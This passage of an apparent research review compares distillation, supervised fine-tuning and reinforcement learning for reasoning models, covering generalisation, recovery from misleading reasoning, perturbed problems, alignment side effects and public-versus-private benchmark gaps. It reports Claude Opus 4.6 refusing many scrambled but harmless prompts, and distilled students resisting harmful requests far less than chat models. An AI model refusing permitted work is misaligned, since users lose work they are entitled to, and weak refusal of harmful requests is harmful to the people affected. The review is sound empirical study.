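The length and content of the traces mattered too. Guha and colleagues removed self-reflection, such as passages beginning "wait", from 12,000 examples. This cut the average trace from about 11,600 tokens to 330 and lowered the student's average score from 51.4% to 26.3%. But cutting 97% of the text must have removed much of the ordinary reasoning as well. A second experiment discarded traces longer than 8,192 tokens and left the rest intact. The average score still fell to 42.3%, although this student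 also had fewer training examples.

Training in one subject raised scores in some other subjects but not all. Students trained on 31,600 answers to questions from the best mathematics source averaged 45.6% on science tests, compared with 29% for the model they started from. They did about as well as students trained on the best science questions. In coding, however, the mathematics-trained students averaged 12.4%, compared with the starting model's 17%. Training on coding questions raised science scores by more than 11 points.

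### Does supervised fine-tuning generalise?

The influential paper *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) suggests that SFT itself is the problem. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to play a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. The test prompt said they counted as 11, 12 and 13, so a model that had learned to read the rules and do the arithmetic should still have succeeded. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%.

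The result was more extreme in a navigation task. The models learned to give compass directions, such as "north", and then had to use relative ones, such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of each step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%. The SFT model's accuracy fell so far probably because it kept answering in compass directions whatever the prompt said. That is a serious failure to follow new instructions, but it does not show that the model got worse at navigating. The models trained by reinforcement learning had also gone through SFT first, which they needed to produce usable answers, so the experiment suggests that later reinforcement learning can prevent or undo the damage.

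In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that SFT on long reasoning traces does generalise under the right conditions. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with traces from a larger Qwen model, keeping only those that reached the right answer. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses in other subjects.

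They then continued for eight passes. Coding rose from the base model's 37.5% to 55.1%, and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 61.8% to 74.4%. The student also became slightly better at following instructions. Several of these scores fell below the base model's before recovering. Early in training, the student's answers became very long and often explored one unproductive path after another. The answers became shorter as its accuracy improved, so it seems to have copied the length of the traces before it learned how to use them.

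The most direct evidence that traces teach a procedure comes from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It requires trial and error and backtracking, but almost no mathematical knowledge. SFT on Countdown traces raised the 14B model's score on the 2024 AIME from 14.7% to 41.7%, and also improved its coding and science scores. Training on traces from coding problems raised the AIME score to 60.3%, compared with 66.0% for mathematics traces.

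The base model had to be strong enough to use the procedure. Training on Countdown raised the AIME score of InternLM2.5-20B, an older and weaker model despite its size, only from 1.7% to 2.3%. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the mathematics traces, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test, even in mathematics, and its answers stayed long. This fits the suspicion that small students copy the appearance of reasoning.

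These results weaken the general claim that SFT only memorises, but they do not overturn the card-game result. Ren and colleagues tested new subjects, whereas Chu and colleagues kept the task and changed its rules. A student could easily do well on new subjects and still fail when the rules change. Ren and colleagues also started from base models, which have fewer trained behaviours to lose than the chat models that many developers fine-tune.

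Their benchmarks were also public and well known. Science questions are outside a student's mathematics training, but they may have been in its base model's pretraining data, so testing on a different subject doesn't guarantee that the questions are new to the student. Some of the gain could come from students using knowledge the base model already had, which would be real progress but could look smaller on new questions.

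### One attempt or many

A model can improve its score either by solving new problems or by becoming more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

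Suppose model A solves every problem 10% of the time, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, A scores 10% and B scores 50%. With 64 attempts, A scores 99.9% and B still scores 50%. An ordinary benchmark would rank B far ahead, although A can solve twice as many problems given enough attempts.

Reinforcement learning moved real models in B's direction. Trained models beat their base models on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

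DeepSeek's 7B student, by contrast, stayed well above its base model however many attempts the researchers allowed, which suggests that R1's traces had taught it to solve problems it could not solve before. If so, the student's first-attempt score understates its gain relative to a model trained by reinforcement learning. But the finding comes from one student, whose training samples from R1 contained facts and worked solutions as well as methods of reasoning.

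*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation let students solve new problems only when it gave them new knowledge. When the traces supplied only patterns of reasoning, accuracy rose on the easier problems and fell on the hardest. Such a student would score higher on a typical benchmark and lower on a harder test, even without contamination.

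### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, usually the correct solution. Other researchers had found that this made answers shorter and more accurate in subjects such as chemistry. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tried it on mathematics and found that the answers became shorter but less accurate.

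The researchers first had DeepSeek's 7B student solve problems with and without the solution in its prompt. Without the solution, it used about 13,000 tokens and 183 words of doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", per answer. With the solution, it used fewer than 1,900 tokens and about 9 such words. They then trained the model with SFT on 800 of its own correct answers. Training on answers written without the solution changed its scores only slightly, but training on answers written with it lowered them sharply.

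| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Answers written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Answers written with the solution | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

The AMC is an easier American contest than the AIME. The model's score fell most in percentage points on the 2024 AIME, but its log-odds fell more on MATH-500 (1.83 against 1.57), so the damage was not confined to the hardest problems. The model had learned to imitate the writing of someone who already knows the answer, which does not help it work out an answer it doesn't have.

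The problem remained when the student wrote its own answers. In this on-policy version, where the teacher was a copy of the model that saw the full solution, the model's score fell by about 40% on the 2024 AIME and by about 15% on AMC. Ordinary reinforcement learning slightly improved both scores. To test whether the lack of expressed doubt was a cause, Kim, Luo and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with a penalty on ten words that express uncertainty. Answers became shorter and scores fell, though by less than under self-distillation. Such words evidently help, perhaps because they give the model a chance to change course.

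The researchers think self-distillation had worked so well in chemistry because the data had little variety. The data contained only six main types of problem, and the test used the same types. When they trained another model on 128 or fewer mathematics problems, self-distillation quickly achieved high scores on those problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. On the AIME and MATH-500 tests, scores fell most for the models trained on the fewest problems. A developer who tested only on familiar types of problem would have seen a faster and better model.

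Learning from a rival's model may not have the same effect, because a rival's reasoning traces normally come from a model that had to find the answer itself, and they include its doubts and wrong turns. The closer parallel is an imitator that trains on tidy summaries of a rival's reasoning.

### Teachers that share the student's base model

On-policy distillation from a separate, stronger teacher can generalise widely, but the choice of teacher matters. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B models as students. They gave each student one teacher derived from its own base model and another derived from a different base model.

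When student and teacher shared a base model, students trained only on short English mathematics problems came close to their teacher on Chinese problems, coding and chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Teachers with a different base model improved students' mathematics but helped much less elsewhere. In the 7B experiment, the unrelated teacher was more accurate than the related one, but its student ended up weaker and gained almost nothing on the chained problems. This is a concern for long tasks, which also require carrying results forward.

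The difficulty of the training problems hardly mattered. Problems that the teacher never solved were as useful as those it always solved, and even primary-school problems gave over 80% of the usual gain. This supports the view that the student learns a way of working rather than particular answers. During training, the student's 16 most likely tokens at each step increasingly overlapped with those of the related teacher, whereas with an unrelated teacher the overlap stayed flat or fell.

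However, related teachers are typically versions of the student with further reinforcement learning, so the student only has to learn what that training added. A student imitating a rival's model doesn't have this advantage. It might still do well with SFT, since Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced their Qwen teacher with DeepSeek's R1. The disadvantage that Li and colleagues found may be specific to on-policy distillation, or to small students that have already learned from another model's traces.

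Broad transfer also spreads a teacher's weaknesses. A student distilled from a mathematics teacher that was poor at science scored lower in science than it had before distillation. When Li and colleagues combined two teachers, giving the mathematics teacher more of the prompts lowered the student's scores in science, coding and following instructions. Developers who merge several specialists cannot assume that each one affects only its own subject.

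### Which conditions decide whether gains carry over

Ren and colleagues evaluated the main conditions on the same two tests. The table shows how many percentage points each student gained over its base model. All but the last row use the 14B model, and every student had the same number of training updates.

| Training | Gain on AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Gain on GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|
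| Full recipe: 20,480 mathematics problems, long traces, eight passes | +51.3 | +19.2 |
| One-eighth as many problems, eight passes | +47.0 | +15.8 |
| All the problems, one pass in smaller batches | +33.3 | +2.7 |
| Countdown traces instead of mathematics | +27.0 | +8.9 |
| Final solutions only, without the reasoning | +2.3 | +4.2 |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | −0.7 | −5.7 |
| Full recipe on an 8B base model | +35.7 | +8.8 |

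The student trained on each problem once kept 65% of the full gain in mathematics but only 14% of the gain in science. The proportions are almost the same in log-odds, so the percentage scale does not explain the difference. With the smaller base model, the imbalance was milder, at 70% of the gain in mathematics and 46% in science. A briefly trained student can therefore score well in the subject it was trained on while having learned little that transfers to other subjects. Longer training helps only up to a point, since 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate made the student worse at almost everything, including mathematics.

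The row without the reasoning shows the controlled test that Orca lacked. The problems and final solutions were the same as in the full recipe, and removing the reasoning eliminated nearly all the gain in mathematics and most of it in science. Training on human-written solutions gave even worse results, which alone would have made SFT look harmful in general.

The variety of problems mattered less than these other conditions. One-eighth of the problems gave most of the benefit, and Guha and colleagues got better results from their two best sources of coding questions than from sixteen. But the drop in coding after mathematics training shows that training on a narrow range of subjects can still leave gaps. Both teams also measured success mainly on exam-style questions, and neither tested work that looks nothing like an exam.

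A well-funded imitator can start from a strong base model and train it as long as necessary. Good reasoning traces may be harder to get, because a company that sells access to its model can hide them and return only the final answer. The imitator would then have to generate the missing reasoning with its own models, and its student's wider abilities would depend on how good those models were.

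## Controlled experiments: robustness and skills lost in copying

In the experiments so far, each student got a clean question and worked on it undisturbed. In practice, a model may have to continue someone else's half-finished attempt or ignore an irrelevant search result. Exam scores poorly predict how well a student handles these conditions.

### Recovering from misleading reasoning

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters for what they call recoverability. On a question the model could answer, they cut off the model's reasoning partway through, added the words "Wait. Let me think" and a passage the model had written about a different question, and let it continue. The original question was still in the prompt, so the model only had to notice that the passage was irrelevant and go back to its earlier work.

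The passage was a fifth as long as the reasoning it came from. The researchers inserted it at five points, from the beginning to 80% of the way through. Their main mathematics results come from 200 questions that all 15 models had answered correctly eight times out of eight, so any failure is due to the interruption. On average, the models recovered 74.9% of the time. The table shows ten of the models, with their average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

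| Model | Training | Benchmark average | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-32B | SFT on 2.84 million examples, then reinforcement learning | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Distillation from other Qwen3 models | 81.1% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning, no distillation | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation from other Qwen3 models | 79.1% | 85.9% |
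| R1's 32B Qwen student | SFT on R1's traces | 72.3% | 69.8% |
| LIMO-32B | SFT on 817 examples | 67.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Distillation from other Qwen3 models | 59.9% | 98.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1's 1.5B student, then reinforcement learning | 55.3% | 82.4% |
| R1's 1.5B Qwen student | SFT on R1's traces | 47.5% | 60.6% |

AM-Thinking-32B had the best benchmark average of all 15 models but recovered only a third of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B almost always recovered. However, distilled models did not do worse as a group. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B had nearly the same benchmark average, and the distilled model recovered more often. The distilled Qwen3-8B also did better than both models trained by reinforcement learning alone, with a larger lead in coding. These models differ in size and training data, so this is only a rough comparison of models with similar scores,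 but it counts against the idea that distillation itself makes models fragile.

The choice of teacher does matter. Li and Goyal trained students from three teachers with similar benchmark scores: AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. They collected each teacher's solutions to a set of about 8,000 mathematics problems, kept only the correct solutions, and used SFT to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on them.

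At each size, the three teachers' students scored about the same on MATH-500, but the students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered significantly less often than the others (p ≤ 0.005, so a difference this large would arise by chance at most once in 200 times). This difference appeared after 300 training steps at the two smaller sizes and was present throughout training at 7 billion parameters. The students had inherited their teacher's weakness even though every solution they learned from was correct. A developer choosing among them by MATH-500 score would not have seen this weakness.

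Students do not simply copy their teacher's recovery rate, however. OpenThinker3-1.5B recovered 95.2% of the time, compared with 79.7% for its teacher, QwQ-32B.

Reinforcement learning repaired the inherited weakness in the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter students of AM-Thinking-32B, after more SFT had stopped helping. Recoverability rose by 15.3 to 28.9 points, which closed the gap with the other teachers' students, while benchmark scores rose by only 5.4 to 7.6 points. Li and Goyal suggest that reinforcement learning rewards a model for recovering from its own messy attempts, whereas SFT mostly shows it successful ones. If so, poor recovery would be a form of compounding error. But AM-Thinking-32B had also gone through reinforcement learning, on 54,000 questions after distillation, so such training does not always solve the problem.

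Very small training sets made recoverability unpredictable. When the researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 600 or 800 carefully chosen examples, versions saved at different points in training had similar benchmark scores but very different recovery rates. With 8,000 or more examples, the rates hardly varied. LIMO-32B's poor result may therefore be partly due to luck.

The interruption did the most harm at the very start. R1's 32B student recovered only 21.0% of the time when the passage came first, but 88.5% of the time when it came 80% of the way through. Models often begin by restating the question, and an early interruption removes that reminder. Leaving the model's first paragraph in place raised the recovery rate of R1's 1.5B student from 60.6% to 89.5%. AM-Thinking-32B improved too, but only from 33.4% to 57.1%. Some of the measured fragility is therefore easy to avoid.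 The test is also odd, because real mistakes are usually subtle errors made while working on the right question, and a model that ignores an obvious distraction might still miss them.

### Using good reasoning from another model

Li and Goyal also tested whether models could build on correct reasoning. For each model, they chose problems it solved at most once in eight attempts and started its answer with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. On mathematics problems that were too hard for all ten models tested, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. Students did not benefit when the reasoning came from their own teacher.

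Even these low scores overstate the models' ability, since 18.6% of the supplied passages already contained the correct answer. The stronger models' style did not cause the low scores, because every model succeeded at least 98% of the time when it got the same kind of help on problems it could already solve.

If copying a teacher had given students most of its skill, they should have been able to finish work the teacher had begun. The result suggests they lacked knowledge or ability needed for the missing part of the solution. But all ten models were either distilled or built on a distilled model, so the test can't show whether an undistilled model of the same strength would have done better.

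### Altered versions of known problems

Changing a familiar problem is an easy way to test whether a model understands it. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, the source of MATH-500. For each problem, they made a simple version that the original method still solves and a hard version that needs a different method.

One problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give talks in a set order and the second speaker must sit between the other two, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard version wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, and in 3 of those 10 it solved the original problem instead.

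| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version | Original to hard, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | −1.51 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | −1.14 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% | −1.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | −1.64 |

All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard versions. In log-odds, o1-mini's score fell further than that of GPT-4o or the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so there is no sign that the problem is confined to small or weak models. Much of the drop must reflect harder mathematics. The researchers read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% to memorised methods that no longer applied. They did not compare distilled models with undistilled ones.

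The results of *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) seem at first to show the pattern people expect from imitators. The team scrambled the text of AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or weaving in a second problem, and told the models how to undo it. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for an open-weight Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and 53% for Nvidia's Nemotron-7B. The 70B Llama model distilled from R1 dropped to zero on some tasks that split words into single characters.

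However, the open-weight models were probably much smaller than the commercial ones, and none had an undistilled counterpart of the same size and ability. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused many of the scrambled prompts. In a separate test, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and marked only the last. Every open-weight model, from those with 7 billion parameters to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, did worse on that problem than when it was given alone. The researchers attribute the drop to the networks' standard design, which keeps earlier reasoning in the model's context. That would affect a model whether or not it was distilled.

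Training on a teacher's explanations can also make a model more robust. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), models had to check altered solutions step by step, including some steps that were unusual but valid. Fine-tuning with distilled explanations raised GPT-OSS 20B's scores on two parts of this task from 54.1% to 76.9% and from 24.1% to 59.0%, although the benefit varied across models. These results fit the coverage argument, since the training was aimed at altered solutions.

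Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that gains carry over either. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that other groups had made by applying reinforcement learning to R1's 1.5B student. Two of them, II-Thought and FastCurl, improved on the 2024 AIME but not significantly on the 2025 exam. Altered problems clearly expose weaknesses that headline benchmarks miss, but so far these weaknesses look common to models in general. None of these studies makes the matched-score comparison that would isolate the effect of copying.

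### Toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and out-of-date knowledge

A student might also lose good behaviors that mathematics tests don't measure. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared three groups of reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. The SFT group had three s1.1 models, the reinforcement-learning group had DeepScaleR and two versions of Qwen3-4B, and the distillation group had four of R1's students. Lower is better in every row except the last.

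| Test | Chat models | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Toxicity, instructions forbid it | 13.5% | 40.9% | 20.9% | 13.8% |
| Stereotyping, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyping, instructions invite bias in general | 1.8% | 6.9% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| Declines questions about news after its training | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

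R1's students stayed close to the chat models on toxicity, while the other two groups did clearly worse. R1's students did best of all the groups on privacy. The prompt contained personal details about five people and asked for one of those details. After three examples in which the assistant declined such requests, R1's students revealed the information 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the chat models and 82.7% for the SFT group. After three examples in which the assistant complied, the rates were 49.7%, 96.5% and 88.2%, respectively.

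But R1's students agreed with stereotypes at least twice as often as the chat models. They were also the least likely to say that they could not know about events in late 2025, after their training data ended. The SFT group scored higher on this, at 77.4%, but its models also declined 73.6% of questions about 2023, which they might have been able to answer. On safety, R1's students scored 20% for resisting harmful requests, compared with 80% for the chat models.

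The three groups overlap in training method. Like the distilled models, the s1.1 models in the SFT group learned by SFT on R1's reasoning traces, but from about 1,000 of them instead of 800,000, so the contrast between "SFT" and "distillation" may mostly reflect the amount and variety of data. DeepScaleR, in the reinforcement-learning group, started as a model distilled from R1.

The chat models are an imperfect baseline too. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), R1's 7B student started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its 8B student from Llama-3.1-8B, neither of which is a chat model, and there is no documented safety training for the students. Because a student cannot lose habits that its base model never had, the comparison is weak evidence that copying causes the differences. It is still useful to someone choosing between finished models, since the mathematics scores don't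 show these differences.

### When another model's style gets in the way

SFT on another model's writing can lower a student's scores in subjects the training didn't cover. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) isolated this effect by changing who wrote the training text while keeping its content the same. GPT-4.1 wrote answers to everyday advice questions that showed concern for animals. Either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, then rewrote the answers to make their reasons more explicit. The student's score on the GPQA science questions stayed higher when it trained on its own rewrites than when it trained on GPT-4.1's.

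The effect on the score depended on how closely the text resembled the student's normal writing. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, were about as harmless as the student's own. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 lowered the score, as GPT-4.1's had. Because Sonnet 5 is the stronger model, the drop can't be explained by the student imitating poor reasoning from GPT-4.1, an older model.

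This confirmed earlier experiments that trained students on other models' answers to generic chat requests. Those students largely kept their scores on short multiple-choice questions and instruction following, but some scored much worse on competition mathematics, especially the hardest problems. Qwen models declined in this way even when the teachers were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and removing the mathematics questions from the training data made no difference.

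The researchers behind those experiments considered four explanations:

- **The student imitates a weak teacher.** This may add to the damage, but it cannot explain why stronger teachers cause it too.
- **The text is so unlike what the student would write that learning it disrupts the network.** Lists of numbers written by another model were even more surprising to the student, yet training on them did much less harm.
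- **Training damages the network at random.** If so, the student should get worse everywhere. But when the training data marked the teacher's answers with one label and the student's own with another, the student did badly only under the teacher's label.
- **The student adopts an unfamiliar way of reasoning that it uses badly.** The researchers favoured this explanation, because a little training on the student's own earlier answers to unrelated requests usually restored most of the lost ability.

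De la Fuente and Conmy found support for this last explanation in a larger model. Qwen3-32B lost some of its GPQA score after SFT on Claude Opus's reasoning about a philosophy of impermanence. Mixing Qwen's own answers to generic requests into the training data prevented most of the loss. Mixing in Claude Sonnet's answers to the same requests did not, so adding generic material was not enough by itself.

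These students had kept much of the ability they seemed to have lost, so their scores understated what they could do, the opposite of score inflation. The repair was sometimes incomplete. With 64 attempts per problem, a damaged student came closer to its original performance without reaching it, and reinforcement learning restored the lost ability less reliably than the student's own answers did.

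Temporary suppression would also explain why Ren and colleagues saw scores fall early in training and then rise above the base model's, as students slowly learned the new way of reasoning. It might explain some of the 14.8 points that Xie and colleagues' student lost in other subjects after learning from larger teachers. If so, an evaluator relying on that score would underestimate the student.

### From small students to very large models

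Controlled experiments like those of Li and Goyal are practical only on fairly small student models, so it matters which of these effects shrink as students get larger.

Some losses clearly depend on the student's size. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation made small students more accurate on a single attempt, but this accuracy did not exceed what the starting student could already achieve with many attempts on any benchmark. On the 2026 AIME, a 4-billion-parameter student solved clearly more problems after distillation than before when both versions had the same number of attempts. With many attempts, one of the 0.6-billion-parameter students solved fewer than before. A skill that the smallest student loses may therefore survive in a student only about seven times as large.

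Recovery does not always improve with model size. R1's Qwen students recovered 60.6% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, 73.5% at 7 billion and 69.8% at 32 billion, although their benchmark averages rose steadily from 47.5% to 72.3%. The damage from an unfamiliar style also appears in large models, including a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Neither effect is limited to very small students, but three or four sizes are too few to predict how strong either would be in a much larger model.

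Differences in training are an even bigger obstacle than size, since copying is at most one of many steps in making an imitator model. DeepScaleR recovered far better than the student it was built from, but AM-Thinking-32B recovered poorly even after reinforcement learning, so results from small models don't establish whether later training would remove an inherited weakness. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight imitator directly, without knowing anything about its training, by inserting misleading passages into its reasoning and seeing whether it recovers.

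## Released models on public and private benchmarks

Evaluators have tested many open-weight models, most of them Chinese, on public and private benchmarks. The developers vary in their use of distillation and mostly do not disclose it. The scores are therefore evidence about open-weight models in general, not about models known to be distilled. Suspicion is strongest for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Gradient's *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026), a blog post by an investment firm, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3.

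If contamination or training aimed at well-known tests raises open-weight models' public scores, these models should trail closed models by more on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, than on public ones. On average they do, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which tests and which closed models evaluators use.

### How long open models take to match a score

One way to compare public and private benchmarks is to measure how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones on each. The lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a given score, measured at a series of scores that are usually 5 percentage points apart. OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 on 20 January 2025, so the lag is about 4.3 months at any score that they were the first closed and first open-weight models to reach.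 Comparing dates at the same score avoids the distortion that affects percentage gaps near the top of a test.

A count of this kind in May 2026 covered 17 benchmarks and about 110 matched scores. The best open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks, which included GPQA Diamond and the general-knowledge test MMLU, and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, which included FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). The gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has since grown on both kinds of benchmark.

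Weaknesses in the data probably exaggerate the private gap. Some of the private tests are only partly private, which could have raised closed models' scores. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, and the ARC-AGI questions have passed through the servers of companies whose models took the test. To keep their questions secret, several evaluators also avoid the Chinese developers' own servers and rent the open-weight models from other companies, whose versions may perform worse because of bugs. In August 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched an index of how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves.

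Other weaknesses have less predictable effects. Developers reported many of the older public scores themselves, such as those on MMLU, and they used different prompts. No benchmark has been run on every model, so the first model recorded at a given score may not have been the first to reach that level. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which results to discard for this reason, and people overruled it in some cases, always to keep a result. The first model to reach a score is also likely to have been a little lucky, which favours closed models if evaluators test more of them. Given all these weaknesses, 8 to 10 months could easily be a month or two too long, but an error large enough to remove the whole difference seems less likely.

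WeirdML, a private test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks, avoids some of these problems because one team runs every model in the same way. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 on it, but was released more than a year later. In August 2025, eleven months after o1-preview was released, no open-weight model had matched o1 on WeirdML, although R1 had equalled o1 on the 2024 AIME that January. R1's mathematics result was a poor guide to its ability on WeirdML, perhaps partly because the two tests need different skills.

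### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compared public and private results for a single model in more detail. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, running the model's weights on hardware it rented. To check that it had set the model up correctly, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, then about eight months old.

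The table compares V4 with Opus 4.6. A negative gap means that V4 was ahead.

| Benchmark | Access | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 72% | 74% | −2 | −0.10 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91% | 90% | 1 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 79% | 74% | 5 | 0.28 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Public | 46% | 32% | 14 | 0.59 |
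| PortBench (software) | Private | 60% | 44% | 16 | 0.65 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 63% | 46% | 17 | 0.69 |

V4 also beat Opus 4.6 on three public mathematics contests, but both models scored above 90% on all of them.

SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench are the best pair for comparing public and private results because both test software engineering. In SWE-Bench Verified, a model has to fix reported problems in well-known open-source projects. In PortBench, which CAISI built itself, it has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. V4's deficit was more than twice as large on PortBench as on SWE-Bench Verified, even when measured in log-odds, so the percentage scale does not explain the difference.

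The conversion is less exact for PortBench because the test gives partial credit. A model's score depends on the share of hidden test cases its program passes, so 44% could mean that the model finished 44% of the tools or got every tool partly working. The log-odds of the score are therefore not the log-odds of completing a task.

The difference between 0.28 and 0.65 is also uncertain. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives standard errors for V4 of 2.8 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 5.4 on PortBench. If Opus 4.6's scores are about as precise as those of the later Opus 4.8, the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. The result is much clearer for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5, which V4 trailed by 0.40 on SWE-Bench Verified and by 1.51 on PortBench. The difference between those gaps is more than three times its standard error.

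CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked tests because V4 did badly on them. But the choice of subjects still affects the total. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, although its published table had three tests of mathematics and only one of abstract reasoning, ARC-AGI-2. A set with less abstract reasoning would probably have put V4 closer to the American models.

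### GLM-5.2 and the choice of comparison model

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and said its coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that it was probably the best open-weight model at the time, with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, far below even Opus 4.6.

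This looks like an inflated reputation, but whether the gap widens depends on which closed model GLM-5.2 is compared with. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by about the same log-odds on SWE-Bench Verified (0.80) as on PortBench (0.77). It trailed GPT-5.5 by 0.34 on SWE-Bench Verified and by 1.60 on PortBench.

GLM-5.2's results don't by themselves establish that it trained too narrowly for public tests, because the American models' ranking also changes between these tests. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified but lost to it by 17 on PortBench, so the same reasoning would make Opus 4.8 just as suspect.

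Effective robustness, a measure developed for image recognition, uses many comparison models at once. CAISI's two reports give SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench scores for five American models. The table gives the PortBench score predicted for each model from its SWE-Bench Verified score, using a line fitted to the log-odds of those five models' scores.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench | Predicted PortBench | Difference in points |
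|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 50% | −9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 52% | −8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | 53% | −12 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 59% | +1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 62% | +16 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 73% | −12 |
| Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% | 78% | +2 |

Both Chinese models did worse on PortBench than the line predicts, but by no more than Opus 4.8 did. Their scores are within the ordinary variation between American models, although five models are too few to measure that variation well.

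The result also depends heavily on GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model with a SWE-Bench Verified score as low as the Chinese ones. Without it, the predictions for V4 and GLM-5.2 rise to about 64%, and both models fall roughly 20 points short of them. That calculation is weaker, though, because it extends the line below the scores of all the models used to fit it.

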